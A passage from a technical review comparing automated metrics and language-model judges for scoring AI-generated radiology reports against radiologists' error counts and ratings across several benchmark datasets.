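| GPT-4's error count | 60% | 47–74% |
| GPT-4 asked directly which report is better | 23% | 13–36% |

Guessing would give 50%, which is inside GREEN's interval. The team concluded that the score reflects preferences better than the error count does, but the overall difference was only five percentage points, much less than the uncertainty in either figure. The difference grew when the radiologists were more confident.

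The width of the intervals suggests that only 50 to 55 cases remained after the exclusions. If so, the radiologists disagreed on almost half the cases, about as often as two people choosing at random. The two reports may have been too similar to rank, since one model wrote both. GPT-4's 23% is lower than guessing would give, but its prompt allowed it to call the reports equal, which presumably counted as a miss because the radiologists had to choose one.

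### A judge trained on another judge's labels

The strongest evidence that GREEN matches experts is therefore the tau for its raw error count, which measures only how similarly GREEN and the experts rank ReXVal's retrieved reports by total errors.

GREEN's training also limits which errors it can detect. Its labels came from GPT-4, and Ostmeier and colleagues report no check of them by radiologists. GREEN can learn to ignore some of GPT-4's random mistakes, but if GPT-4 consistently misses an error, GREEN learns to miss it too. The results by type of error are consistent with this. GPT-4's counts matched the average radiologist's in 32% of reports for unsupported findings and 40% for omissions, close to GREEN's 34% and 38%. Agreement between GREEN and GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A developer who wants to check GREEN's verdicts needs a radiologist or an automated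 judge that doesn't depend on GPT-4.

### CheXprompt, FineRadScore and RadFact

Three other judges from 2024 also use language models, but to produce different outputs. The table shows the results each judge would give the two candidates if it read the reports correctly, and each judge's tau for total errors on ReXVal. For CheXprompt and FineRadScore, lower results are better.

| Judge | Result | Candidate A | Candidate B | Tau on ReXVal |
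|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Score from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| CheXprompt | Significant errors | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| FineRadScore | Sum of severity grades | 1 | 4 | 0.70 with GPT-4, 0.74 with Claude 3 Opus |
| RadFact | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

CheXprompt, originally named G-Rad, is GPT-4 with a prompt that asks it to count the six types of error at two levels of significance. Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, tested it more fairly than most. They left out one ReXVal radiologist at a time and used the average of the other five as the standard. The left-out radiologist's total differed from this average by 0.71 errors per report, and GPT-4 Turbo's differed by 0.55. Comparing totals with an average penalizes a radiologist who is consistently strict or lenient, so the result shows only that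 GPT-4 Turbo's totals are typical of a radiologist's. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo counted too many errors and agreed much less well with the radiologists.

The team then used CheXprompt to grade their own report generator. They had also used GPT-4 to prepare part of the generator's training data, so the judge was not fully independent of the generator.

FineRadScore uses GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to find the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make the candidate agree with the reference. The model grades each correction from 1, for an error that calls for no action, to 4, for an emergency, and FineRadScore adds up the grades. B's false statement that there is no pneumothorax should get a 4, and A's omission of the calcification should get a 1. However, four trivial errors still add up to the same score as one emergency.

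Huang, Banerjee and colleagues also gave FineRadScore paraphrased reports that meant the same as the reference and so needed no corrections. GPT-4 made an average of 0.75 corrections per report and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5, although most of these corrections had the lowest grade. Claude had the higher tau on ReXVal, so a developer choosing by tau would have picked the model that was more likely to treat a change in wording as an error. Candidate A, which is almost entirely a paraphrase, could lose several points this way.

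RadFact checks reports sentence by sentence, without a list of error types. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) use Meta's open model Llama 3 to check each sentence of the candidate against the reference and each sentence of the reference against the candidate. Precision is the share of candidate sentences that follow from the reference, and it falls when the candidate makes unsupported claims. Recall is the share of reference sentences that follow from the candidate, and it falls when the candidate omits something. The table reports the F1 score, which combines the two.

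Both of A's sentences follow from the reference, so its precision is 1, but it omits the calcification, so its recall is 2/3. B's precision and recall are both 2/3. A's harmless omission therefore lowers its recall as much as the denied pneumothorax lowers B's. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact does not grade clinical significance and that a sentence with one wrong detail is marked entirely wrong. On the basic task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a report, Llama 3 was right 92% of the time.

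The order of the judges on ReXVal does not hold on every dataset. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on RaTE-Eval, a set of reports from nine types of imaging that experts had scored from 0 to 5. All three ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. GREEN's prompt and formula reached a tau of 0.42, and RadFact reached 0.31. FineRadScore, which had beaten the GREEN score on ReXVal, reached only 0.14. The raw error count from GREEN's prompt, which had come so close to the radiologists on ReXVal, fell to 0.20. This may be partly because the experts gave overall scores instead of counting errors.

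## RadEvalExpert: the same judges tested on reports written by AI

Radiologists wrote all of ReXVal's candidates, so a high tau on that set doesn't show that a judge can rank the AI drafts it is meant for. In 2025, *RadEval* introduced RadEvalExpert, a set of marked reports in which AI models wrote all the candidates. Most of the metrics that had done well on ReXVal did badly on RadEvalExpert.

### The 624 candidates

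The set has 208 references from three public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K). Of these, 60 are impressions and 148 are findings sections, the longer part of the report, which ReXVal left out. Three report generators (CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model released with CheXpert Plus) supplied three candidates for each reference.

Board-certified radiologists counted the significant and insignificant errors in each candidate report, using ReXVal's six error types plus a seventh for garbled or ungrammatical text. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the experts, so there is no human benchmark for a judge's tau on this set.

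This test also used a different GREEN model from the one Ostmeier and colleagues validated on ReXVal. The *RadEval* team trained a smaller version, based on Google's Gemma-2B, on GREEN's original data and additional pairs from other types of scan. They describe it as performing comparably to the larger versions.

### Much lower agreement

The table compares the results with Ostmeier and colleagues' figures for ReXVal. The middle column comes from *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, which ran the same software and compared its scores with the radiologists' total error counts. A higher tau means closer agreement.

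| Metric | ReXVal, total errors | RadEvalExpert, total errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.25) |
| SRR-BERT | – | 0.14 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
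| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.02) |
| CheXbert, all labels | – | −0.17 | −0.07 (−0.14 to −0.01) |

SRR-BERT works like CheXbert but has 55 labels instead of 14. GREEN did best, with a tau of 0.18. With no ties, that means it ordered only 59 of every 100 pairs as the radiologists did, compared with about 82 on ReXVal and 50 by guessing. The intervals for ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and BLEU all include zero.

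CheXbert tended to give higher scores to reports with more significant errors when *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* used only five common conditions (tau = 0.14). With all the labels, the correlation was negative (tau = −0.17).

### Pooled and within-study correlation

All these figures are pooled, meaning they compare every candidate with every other, regardless of patient. The 624 candidates make 194,376 pairs, but only 624 of those pairs (about 0.3%) consist of two reports on the same image.

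A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose radiologists find 4, 5 and 6 significant errors in three candidate reports on a very sick patient's X-ray, and 0, 1 and 2 in three candidates for a healthy patient's. A judge counts 6, 5 and 4 errors in the first three and 2, 1 and 0 in the others, so it ranks both sets exactly backwards. Of the fifteen possible pairs of reports, it gets the six about the same patient wrong and the nine about different patients right. Its pooled tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, slightly better than GREEN's.

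A within-study tau compares only candidates for the same image, and here it would be −1. It is more useful to a developer choosing between two generators, while the pooled tau suits a hospital deciding which of today's drafts most need checking.

GREEN's within-study tau with significant errors was 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30), close to its pooled result. BERTScore reached 0.16 and BLEU 0.15, although neither had shown any relation when pooled. Both scores depend heavily on the length and phrasing of the reference, so they are hard to compare between patients. This matters less within a study, where all three candidates share a reference. BLEU's figure comes from only 89 of the 208 studies, presumably because it often gave the candidates identical scores.

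Differences between the collections may also explain CheXbert's reversed result. In *RadEval*'s comparison of generators, CheXagent's findings sections had a CheXbert F1 of 55.1 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR and 5.5 on ReXGradient-160K, but their GREEN score was higher on ReXGradient-160K (44.5) than on MIMIC-CXR (29.6). If the ReXGradient reports are in fact better, CheXbert would misorder many pairs of reports on patients from different collections, even if it ranked the candidate reports for each image well.

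Pooling also rewards a judge for tracking report length. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* tested a baseline that counts the findings in the two reports without checking whether they are correct. The baseline's pooled tau with total errors was 0.26, higher than GREEN's. Among candidate reports for the same image, the baseline scored only 0.10 on a similar statistic, and the study's own judge fell from 0.40 to 0.21.

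### Omissions and unsupported findings

*RadEval* also compared each metric's score with the radiologists' counts of each type of significant error within each study. No metric reliably tracked any of the six clinical error types except omissions. The tau with omission counts was 0.51 for SRR-BERT, 0.50 for CheXbert and 0.25 for GREEN. Label-based metrics have an advantage here because a condition missing from the report usually means a missing label.

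For unsupported findings, the highest tau was GREEN's 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. No metric clearly correlated with errors of location or severity either. This is a demanding test, because each score reflects all of a report's errors but is compared with only one type. Still, a developer who relied on these scores could easily miss that a new version of a generator had started reporting pneumonia in patients who don't have it.

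### Why AI drafts may be harder to rank

Report length predicts the number of errors less well on RadEvalExpert than on ReXVal. *RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that ReXVal reports of under ten words commonly have no errors, while those of over 25 words average more than three.

The candidates are also much further from their references than ReXVal's near-matches. The three generators behind RadEvalExpert had average BLEU scores between 3.0 and 5.7 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR findings sections. With so little overlap, differences in score may mostly reflect style. Because the generators all work from the same image, they may also miss the same things, leaving less difference between candidates for a judge to detect.

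Some of the drop could come from noisier marks in RadEvalExpert, since ReXVal averages the marks of six radiologists, which evens out individual strictness. But noise can't be the main explanation, because Corbière and colleagues later reached 0.52 on the same significant-error counts, which shows that the marks contain a good deal of information that GREEN missed.

### VERT and RaTE-Eval

*VERT* (Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger language models would be better judges. It ran current commercial models with the prompts of several existing judges on RadEvalExpert's 148 findings sections, with three candidates each, and on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging.

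Zhao and colleagues built RaTE-Eval from hospital reports covering 22 body parts. Its candidates, like ReXVal's, are human reports about other scans, and the team selected them with several similarity metrics. The marks differ from ReXVal's because Zhao and colleagues thought that radiologists could not reliably count every error in a long report and that many of the errors would hardly matter. They asked the radiologists instead to estimate what share of the diagnoses the candidate got right, on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means half and 4 means three-quarters. Bologna and colleagues used the 370 test pairs.

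They also wrote their own judge, VERT. Its prompt is the same as GREEN's, except that after listing the errors, the model also gives the report an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1. GREEN's formula gives candidate B, which denies the tension pneumothorax, a score of 0.67, but with VERT the model could give it 0.1.

| Judge | RadEvalExpert, GPT-4.1 mini | RadEvalExpert, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RaTE-Eval, GPT-4.1 mini | RaTE-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
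|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN prompt, error count | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GREEN prompt, score | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| RadFact | 0.29 | – | 0.32 | – |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The figures differ by about 0.01 between versions of the paper. VERT's lead over the GREEN score is 0.02 to 0.04, and the statistical uncertainty in a single figure is about 0.03, so the lead is modest at best. Stricter instructions didn't help, and GPT-4.1 mini's tau on RadEvalExpert fell to 0.24 when the team told it to use a formula that counts each significant error double and each insignificant error half. The team also tested CRIMSON, which weights errors by how dangerous they are, and concluded that recent fine-grained methods did not agree with radiologists better than GREEN does.

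VERT's agreement also varied with the type of scan and the body part. With GPT-4.1 as the model, tau on RaTE-Eval was 0.56 for CT, 0.46 for MRI and 0.36 for CT angiography, which images blood vessels. By body part, it ranged from 0.65 for the spine to 0.14 for the neck, but the neck figure comes from 11 pairs.

### Error counts and overall scores

In the top row of the table, the same answers from the same model, reduced to an error count, gave the best result on RadEvalExpert and one of the worst on RaTE-Eval. The most likely reason is that the experts in the two datasets answered different questions.

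Suppose one candidate report describes a complicated CT scan and gets nine findings right and three wrong, while another describes a simple X-ray and gets one right and one wrong. All the errors are significant. Radiologists who count errors would put the X-ray report ahead, because it has one error and the CT report has three. Radiologists using RaTE-Eval's scale would give the CT report a 4 and the X-ray report a 3, because 75% of the CT report's findings are correct, compared with 50% of the X-ray report's. GREEN's formula also favours the CT report, by 0.75 to 0.50. So even a judge that made no mistakes would disagree with one of the two groups of radiologists, and which one would depend on whether it reported a count or a score.

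Numerical simulations by Bologna and colleagues support this account, and other studies have found the same effect. On 200 RadEvalExpert pairs, the judge in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* had a tau of 0.32 when the team added up the discrepancies it found and 0.11 when they converted the same judgements into an F1 score. *CRIMSON* (2026) found that error counts agreed better with the ReXVal radiologists, who had also counted errors, than its composite score did.

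The two sets differ in more than the question put to the experts. BERTScore had almost no correlation with RadEvalExpert's error counts, but in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* its correlation on RaTE-Eval was 0.47. Part of that is probably due to RaTE-Eval's human-written candidates, some of which BERTScore had helped to select. The pattern also didn't hold for Gemini 3 Flash, whose error count from GREEN's prompt had no significant correlation with the experts' marks on either set.

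Readers can therefore learn little about a judge from a published tau unless they know which question the experts answered. Neither question is obviously the right one for patient care, since neither a count nor a percentage shows how dangerous the worst error is.

### Over-counting and under-counting

Even the judges with the best tau did not count errors accurately. Bologna and colleagues compared the judges' average counts with the radiologists' on the RadEvalExpert reports in which radiologists had found 1 to 12 significant errors. Most combinations of model and prompt overcounted when the radiologists had found fewer than six errors and undercounted when they had found more. Recent commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same bias. VERT with GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the radiologists' counts, and GREEN's prompt with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, was furthest from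 them.

A developer who uses such counts to compare a good generator with a poor one will see a smaller gap than a radiologist would. Tau will not show this because it depends only on rank order.

Some of the bias may be a statistical artefact, because radiologists' counts are partly due to chance. The reports with the lowest counts will include some in which the radiologist happened to overlook an error, and a judge that counted those reports correctly would appear to over-count. Similarly, some of the highest counts will be too high, and a correct judge would appear to under-count those reports. Separating the judge's mistakes from the radiologists' requires reports in which the true number of errors is known.

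### Planted errors

Bologna and colleagues made such reports by planting errors in RaTE-Eval's references. GPT-4.1 inserted one, two or three significant errors of a single type and left the rest of the text unchanged. One example in its instructions adds a 1.5 cm liver lesion to a normal CT report. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 checked that each change was plausible for that scan and body part, and the team dropped any report that still failed after five attempts. They planted 2,064 unsupported findings and 2,130 omissions.

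All the judges detected most of the unsupported findings. They did worse on omissions, which they under-counted whenever a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the model, the tau between the number of errors planted and the number found was as follows.

| Judge | Unsupported findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN prompt | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| VERT | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| VERT with ten marked examples | 0.87 | 0.74 |

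VERT's prompt keeps GREEN's instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. That instruction can't fully explain the difference, since the judges did report unsupported findings, which appear only in the candidate. The models may instead have grouped several missing findings into one error. An unsupported finding is also visible in the candidate's text, whereas a judge can detect an omission only by checking each finding in the reference against the candidate.

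Omissions matter particularly for oversight because they put nothing false in the text, so a doctor who reads only the draft cannot notice them.

These results seem to contradict *RadEval*'s, in which the metrics tracked omissions but not unsupported findings, but the tasks differ a great deal. A planted finding is the only false statement in a copy of the reference, while an unsupported finding in a real AI draft appears among many other discrepancies. On RadEvalExpert's real drafts, Bologna and colleagues found that the judges' counts of omissions and unsupported findings agreed with the radiologists' about equally well, with taus between 0.52 and 0.59. For the four rarer error types, which include wrong location and wrong severity, the taus were only 0.26 to 0.47. The judges' near-perfect detection of planted findings is therefore probably an upper limit on how well they would do in practice.

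### Longer reasoning

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can set how much they reason. Bologna and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons longer agrees better with experts, using GREEN's prompt and score on RaTE-Eval.

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.441 | 0.449 | 0.359 | 0.200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.434 | 0.432 | 0.299 | 0.205 |
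| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.041 | – | 0.285 | – |

For both Claude models, agreement fell by more than half between low and high reasoning effort. Between medium and high effort, GPT-5 fell from 0.367 to 0.351 and GPT-5 mini from 0.348 to 0.275. Only Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B improved with more reasoning, and both had started with almost no agreement.

The paper doesn't establish why agreement fell. A model that reasons for longer may list more small discrepancies and call more of them significant, which would lower its GREEN score for reports that the radiologists considered broadly correct. If so, some of the lost agreement could come from the model reading more closely than a 0-to-5 rating requires, and the result might not hold if the comparison used error counts instead.

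Newer or larger models weren't reliably better judges either. Among nine models given VERT's prompt, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, had the highest tau on RaTE-Eval at 0.50, while GPT-5 at low effort reached 0.33. The choice of model may matter less when the procedure is more structured, since seven of the eight models that Corbière and colleagues tried in their own judge performed almost identically on RadEvalExpert.

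### Training a judge on one set of marks

A team with enough expert marks can train a judge on them. Bologna and colleagues did this with Qwen3 30B, using about 1,300 of RaTE-Eval's training reports. They trained the model to predict the radiologists' score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, from the two reports. Its tau on the RaTE-Eval test pairs was 0.578, the highest of any judge in the study. It scored the whole test set in 36 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 with VERT's prompt.

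On RadEvalExpert, the same model's tau was 0.185. A judge trained to give overall scores should lose some agreement when the experts have counted errors, but untrained GPT-4.1 mini with VERT's prompt fell only from 0.445 to 0.359 between the two sets. So most of the trained model's loss must come from what it learned about RaTE-Eval specifically, such as the habits of the radiologists who marked it or the style of its human-written candidate reports. The trained model returns a number without listing any errors, so a user who applied it to a new kind of report would have no explanation to check and might not notice the decline.

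Adding marked examples to the prompt was a milder version of the same approach. Ten random examples from RadEvalExpert raised GPT-4.1 mini's agreement to 0.405 on RadEvalExpert and 0.490 on RaTE-Eval. Ten from RaTE-Eval raised it to 0.487 on RaTE-Eval but lowered it slightly, to 0.349, on RadEvalExpert.

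## ReEvalMed and related tests: telling harmful errors from harmless rewording

A judge can disagree with radiologists because it misses errors or because it counts harmless differences as errors, and tau doesn't show which. Planting errors in a copy of a report, as Bologna and colleagues did, tests only for missed errors.

Several research groups have therefore built tests with two kinds of edited report. In some reports they change a fact but keep almost all the wording, and in others they reword the text but keep the facts. A good judge should lower its score for the first kind and accept the second. For the 75-year-old patient, Candidate B is roughly an example of the first kind and Candidate A of the second.

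### ReXamine-Global: one candidate, two references

For *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The styles differed widely. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, and the German ones were machine translations.

GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of a sample from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. It then created a candidate report by changing a few lines of the rewritten version, for instance by stating that a condition was absent when it was present. Each metric scored the candidate twice, once against the hospital's original report and once against the rewritten version. Both references should contain the same findings, so the two scores should match.

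A hospital physician and a trainee radiologist also counted the candidates' errors. The last two columns give the range of Spearman correlations between each metric and those counts across the six hospitals. A positive correlation means the metric tended to give worse scores to reports with more errors.

| Metric | Average score, original reference | Average score, standardised reference | Correlation, original | Correlation, standardised |
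|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.69 to 0.74 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.85 to 0.87 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.65 to 0.71 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| CheXbert | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.83 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| RadCliQ-v1 (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.70 | −0.66 to −0.51 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
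| FineRadScore, lines to correct | 3.6 to 4.9 | 3.3 to 4.6 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

The seventh metric, the original RadCliQ, behaved much like the newer version. Every metric except FineRadScore gave significantly better scores at all six hospitals when the reference matched the candidate's style. Some of that improvement has little to do with style, because GPT-4 was instructed to leave the other lines exactly as they were, so each candidate was close to an edited copy of the standardised report.

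At every hospital, BLEU-2 tended to give higher scores to reports with more errors. One Australian candidate scored 0.42 despite six errors, because most of them changed only a word or two, such as "left" for "right". Another had a single error and scored 0.09. Its original was one sentence long, and the candidate had added several phrases ruling out other problems.

FineRadScore was the only metric with a positive correlation everywhere. It may have had an advantage because GPT-4 both planted the errors and did the judging. A clinician checked only ten of the standardised reports, so some of the others may have gained or lost a finding. With 40 reports per hospital, the differences between hospitals are uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues write that FineRadScore's correlation rose at every site after standardisation, but their figures show that it fell from 0.60 to 0.52 at the Saudi hospital.

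### Rewriting only the reference

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, isolated style more cleanly by introducing no errors. They took reports from nine generators and rewrote the reference reports in up to 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings or substituting near-synonyms. Radiologists compared 480 of the rewritten references with the originals and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same care.

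The scores often changed anyway. In one case, a generator missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but described the normal findings correctly. GREEN gave the report 0.833, the score its formula produces for five matched findings and one significant error. When the reference summarised the normal findings in a broader phrase, GREEN found no matches and gave the same report 0.

These changes affect some generators more than others because each phrases its reports differently. On MIMIC-CXR, condensing the normal findings in the references moved the generator Libra from first to second on RadCliQ-v1 and CheXOne from third to first. A developer comparing generators may therefore be measuring whose wording is closer to that of the hospital that supplied the references. CRIMSON was the most stable of the main metrics, partly because it ignores normal findings.

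### CTest-Metric: rewording and errors in CT reports

CT reports are denser than X-ray reports and use a wider vocabulary. Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, ran three tests of eight metrics on chest CT reports:

- A small Llama model reworded reports from seven generators, and the team measured how far each score moved.
- The same model planted one, two or many errors in the radiologists' reports.
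- Clinical experts rated 175 generated reports, chosen because the metrics disagreed about them most.

Rewording lowered the scores of wording-based metrics by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from −42% to +69%. The two most stable metrics were GREEN and CRG. CRG compares lists of conditions and was designed for CT.

In the second test, GREEN's score fell by 0.08 with one planted error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with many. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 even with many errors. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found a similar weakness with spine MRI reports. Rearranging the text lowered BERTScore by 11.5%, while swapping anatomical locations lowered scores by only 5.3%.

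GREEN also agreed best with the experts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, followed by RadGraph F1 at 0.53. CRG had done very well on rewording, but its correlation with the experts was negative. A metric that gave every report the same score would pass any rewording test, so stability is of little use unless the metric also reacts to errors.

GREEN's 0.70 comes from only two reviewers and from unusual cases, because the team selected reports on which the metrics conflicted. Nobody independently checked whether the Llama model had kept the meaning of the reports it reworded or had inserted the requested errors.

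### The 400 ReEvalMed pairs

*ReEvalMed* uses 400 pairs of reports, half containing a clinically significant error and half containing only a harmless difference. To make the pairs, the team had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from ReXVal, making one targeted change at a time. Clinicians reviewed every pair.

The changes cover 12 aspects of a report. Four of them (location, severity, description and comparison with earlier scans) have 30 harmful and 30 harmless pairs each, divided equally among omissions, unsupported statements and inaccuracies. The other eight are negation, type of scan, size or distance, internal contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, language mistakes and style, with ten harmful and ten harmless pairs each.

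Discrimination is the share of harmful pairs that a judge marks as containing a significant error. In one harmful pair, the reference describes a 3 cm mass in the lingula, part of the left lung, and the candidate describes an 8 cm mass. Robustness is the share of harmless pairs that the judge accepts as harmless. In one harmless pair, "New left retrocardiac opacity" becomes "New opacity behind the heart on the left side".

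Neither rate is informative alone. A judge that flags every report scores 100% on discrimination and 0% on robustness, and one that flags reports by coin toss scores about 50% on both.

Some of the labels are debatable. One pair labelled harmless changes "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present", but a doctor might well prescribe antibiotics only for the second. Radiologists often disagree with a test's designers about which errors are significant. When Corbière and colleagues planted errors that were all meant to be significant, radiologists graded 71% of the unsupported findings insignificant.

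The pairs also differ in length. The team kept the surrounding text in the harmful pairs but often cut it from the harmless ones, so that metrics couldn't give high scores for overall similarity. This makes the test very hard for metrics that measure similarity. Seven of the nine metrics in the original study scored the harmful reports higher on average than the harmless ones. BLEU averaged 78 out of 100 on harmful pairs and 42 on harmless ones. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a harmless rewording would usually be part of a full report too.

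GREEN averaged 74.3 on the harmful pairs and 74.8 on the harmless ones, and its formula may partly explain why the averages are so close. If GREEN correctly finds the one error in a full report with four other findings, the score falls only from 1 to 0.8. If it wrongly finds an error in a harmless pair cut down to a single finding, the score falls from 1 to 0. A judge could therefore catch many of the real errors and still have averages like these.

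### Eleven metrics and eight language models

Average scores don't show how many individual reports a judge gets wrong. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, converted the scores of eleven metrics into verdicts by setting a cut-off below which a report counts as significantly wrong. Raising the cut-off flags more reports, which increases discrimination and reduces robustness. For each metric, the team used the test pairs themselves to choose the cut-off that made the lower of these two rates as high as possible, so the results slightly overstate the metrics' performance.

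| Metric | Discrimination | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19% | 19% |
| BERTScore | 24% | 24% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert | 47% | 49% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80% | 56% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75% | 80.5% |

BLEU was wrong about 81% of the time, far worse than chance, which shows how strongly the difference in length between the pairs affects it. GREEN's two rates average 47.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. RadFact and FineRadScore did much better, but Lu and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.1, a far more capable model than the one inside GREEN. CRIMSON had the best balance.

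The team then gave the pairs directly to eight language models and asked each model to list the differences between the two reports and sort them into critical, significant and insignificant. A report with at least one critical or significant difference counted as flagged. In a second version, the model listed the differences without grading them, then judged the severity of each one in a separate step.

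| Model | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% | 98% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% | 65% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100% | 23% | 96% | 52.5% |
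| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8% | 95.5% | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49% | 9% | 67% | 67.5% |

With one pass, seven of the eight models caught more than 90% of the harmful errors, but their robustness ranged from 8% to 84%. Most were good at noticing changes but poor at recognising when a change didn't matter. Medical training did not guarantee better judgement. Hulu-Med, a medical model, flagged every harmful pair but accepted only 23% of the harmless ones. All eight models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

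The scoring rule probably makes robustness look somewhat worse than it is. A harmless pair counts as accepted only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference. A judge that reports no differences gets no credit, even though that is a reasonable answer to a pure paraphrase. This would help explain how MedGemma-4B could score so low on both rates in one pass.

GPT-5.1's results also depended on the procedure. Within FineRadScore, it scored 86.5% on discrimination and 68.5% on robustness. FineRadScore's tuned cut-off gives it a slight advantage in this comparison, but the difference in robustness is large.

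### Judging severity separately

Asking models to detect errors and judge their severity in separate passes, so that they did one task at a time, made little difference on average. The mean of discrimination and robustness across all eight models was 67% with one pass and 68% with two. On this combined measure, three models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5.1 gained 27 points of robustness and lost only 3.5 of discrimination, while Sonnet 4.5 lost 33 points of robustness.

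The two-pass procedure explains much of this. The model lists every difference in the first pass, and the report is flagged if the model judges any of them significant in the second. A longer list therefore creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the list contains three harmless differences, and the model has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging each one significant. The probability that the report is accepted is then 0.8³, or about 51%.

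The second pass can also be too lenient. It can dismiss a real error that the first pass found, but it can't recover one that the first pass missed. With two passes, Gemini 3 Pro's robustness rose by 22 points while its discrimination fell by 29. Some of that may be a formatting problem, because many two-pass answers from Gemini and LingShu didn't fit the required categories.

Separating the steps therefore leaves the hard part, deciding what matters, to the same model with the same standards. Other medical judges have the same difficulty. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that handle patient records. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts examined, the judge's explanation noted that a value contradicted the patient's record. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that adding examples to the prompts helped judges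 of medical chatbots detect omissions, but did not help them tell which omissions were serious.

### Training on 4,000 synthetic pairs

Lu and colleagues next tried to train small models to tell significant errors from harmless differences. They sampled 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two altered versions of each, one with a significant error and one with a harmless difference. A clinician reviewed 400 of the 4,000 pairs of original and altered reports and found problems with 28, or 7%. One of the 28 was supposed to contain a significant error, but its two reports were identical.

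In the first stage of training, the models learned to produce the correct list of differences and severity labels. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two answers. Here, one answer had the right severity label and the other had the label reversed.

| Model | Discrimination before | Robustness before | Discrimination after | Robustness after |
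|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one pass | 96.5% | 8% | 86% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, two passes | 95.5% | 9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, one pass | 49% | 9% | 75.5% | 80% |
| MedGemma-4B, two passes | 67% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 90.5% |

Training greatly reduced the false alarms, but with two passes it also raised the share of harmful errors Qwen missed from 4.5% to 21.5%. MedGemma improved on both rates in one pass. Its robustness had already risen from 9% to 93% after the first stage, though some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the judge gets credit only if it lists a harmless difference.

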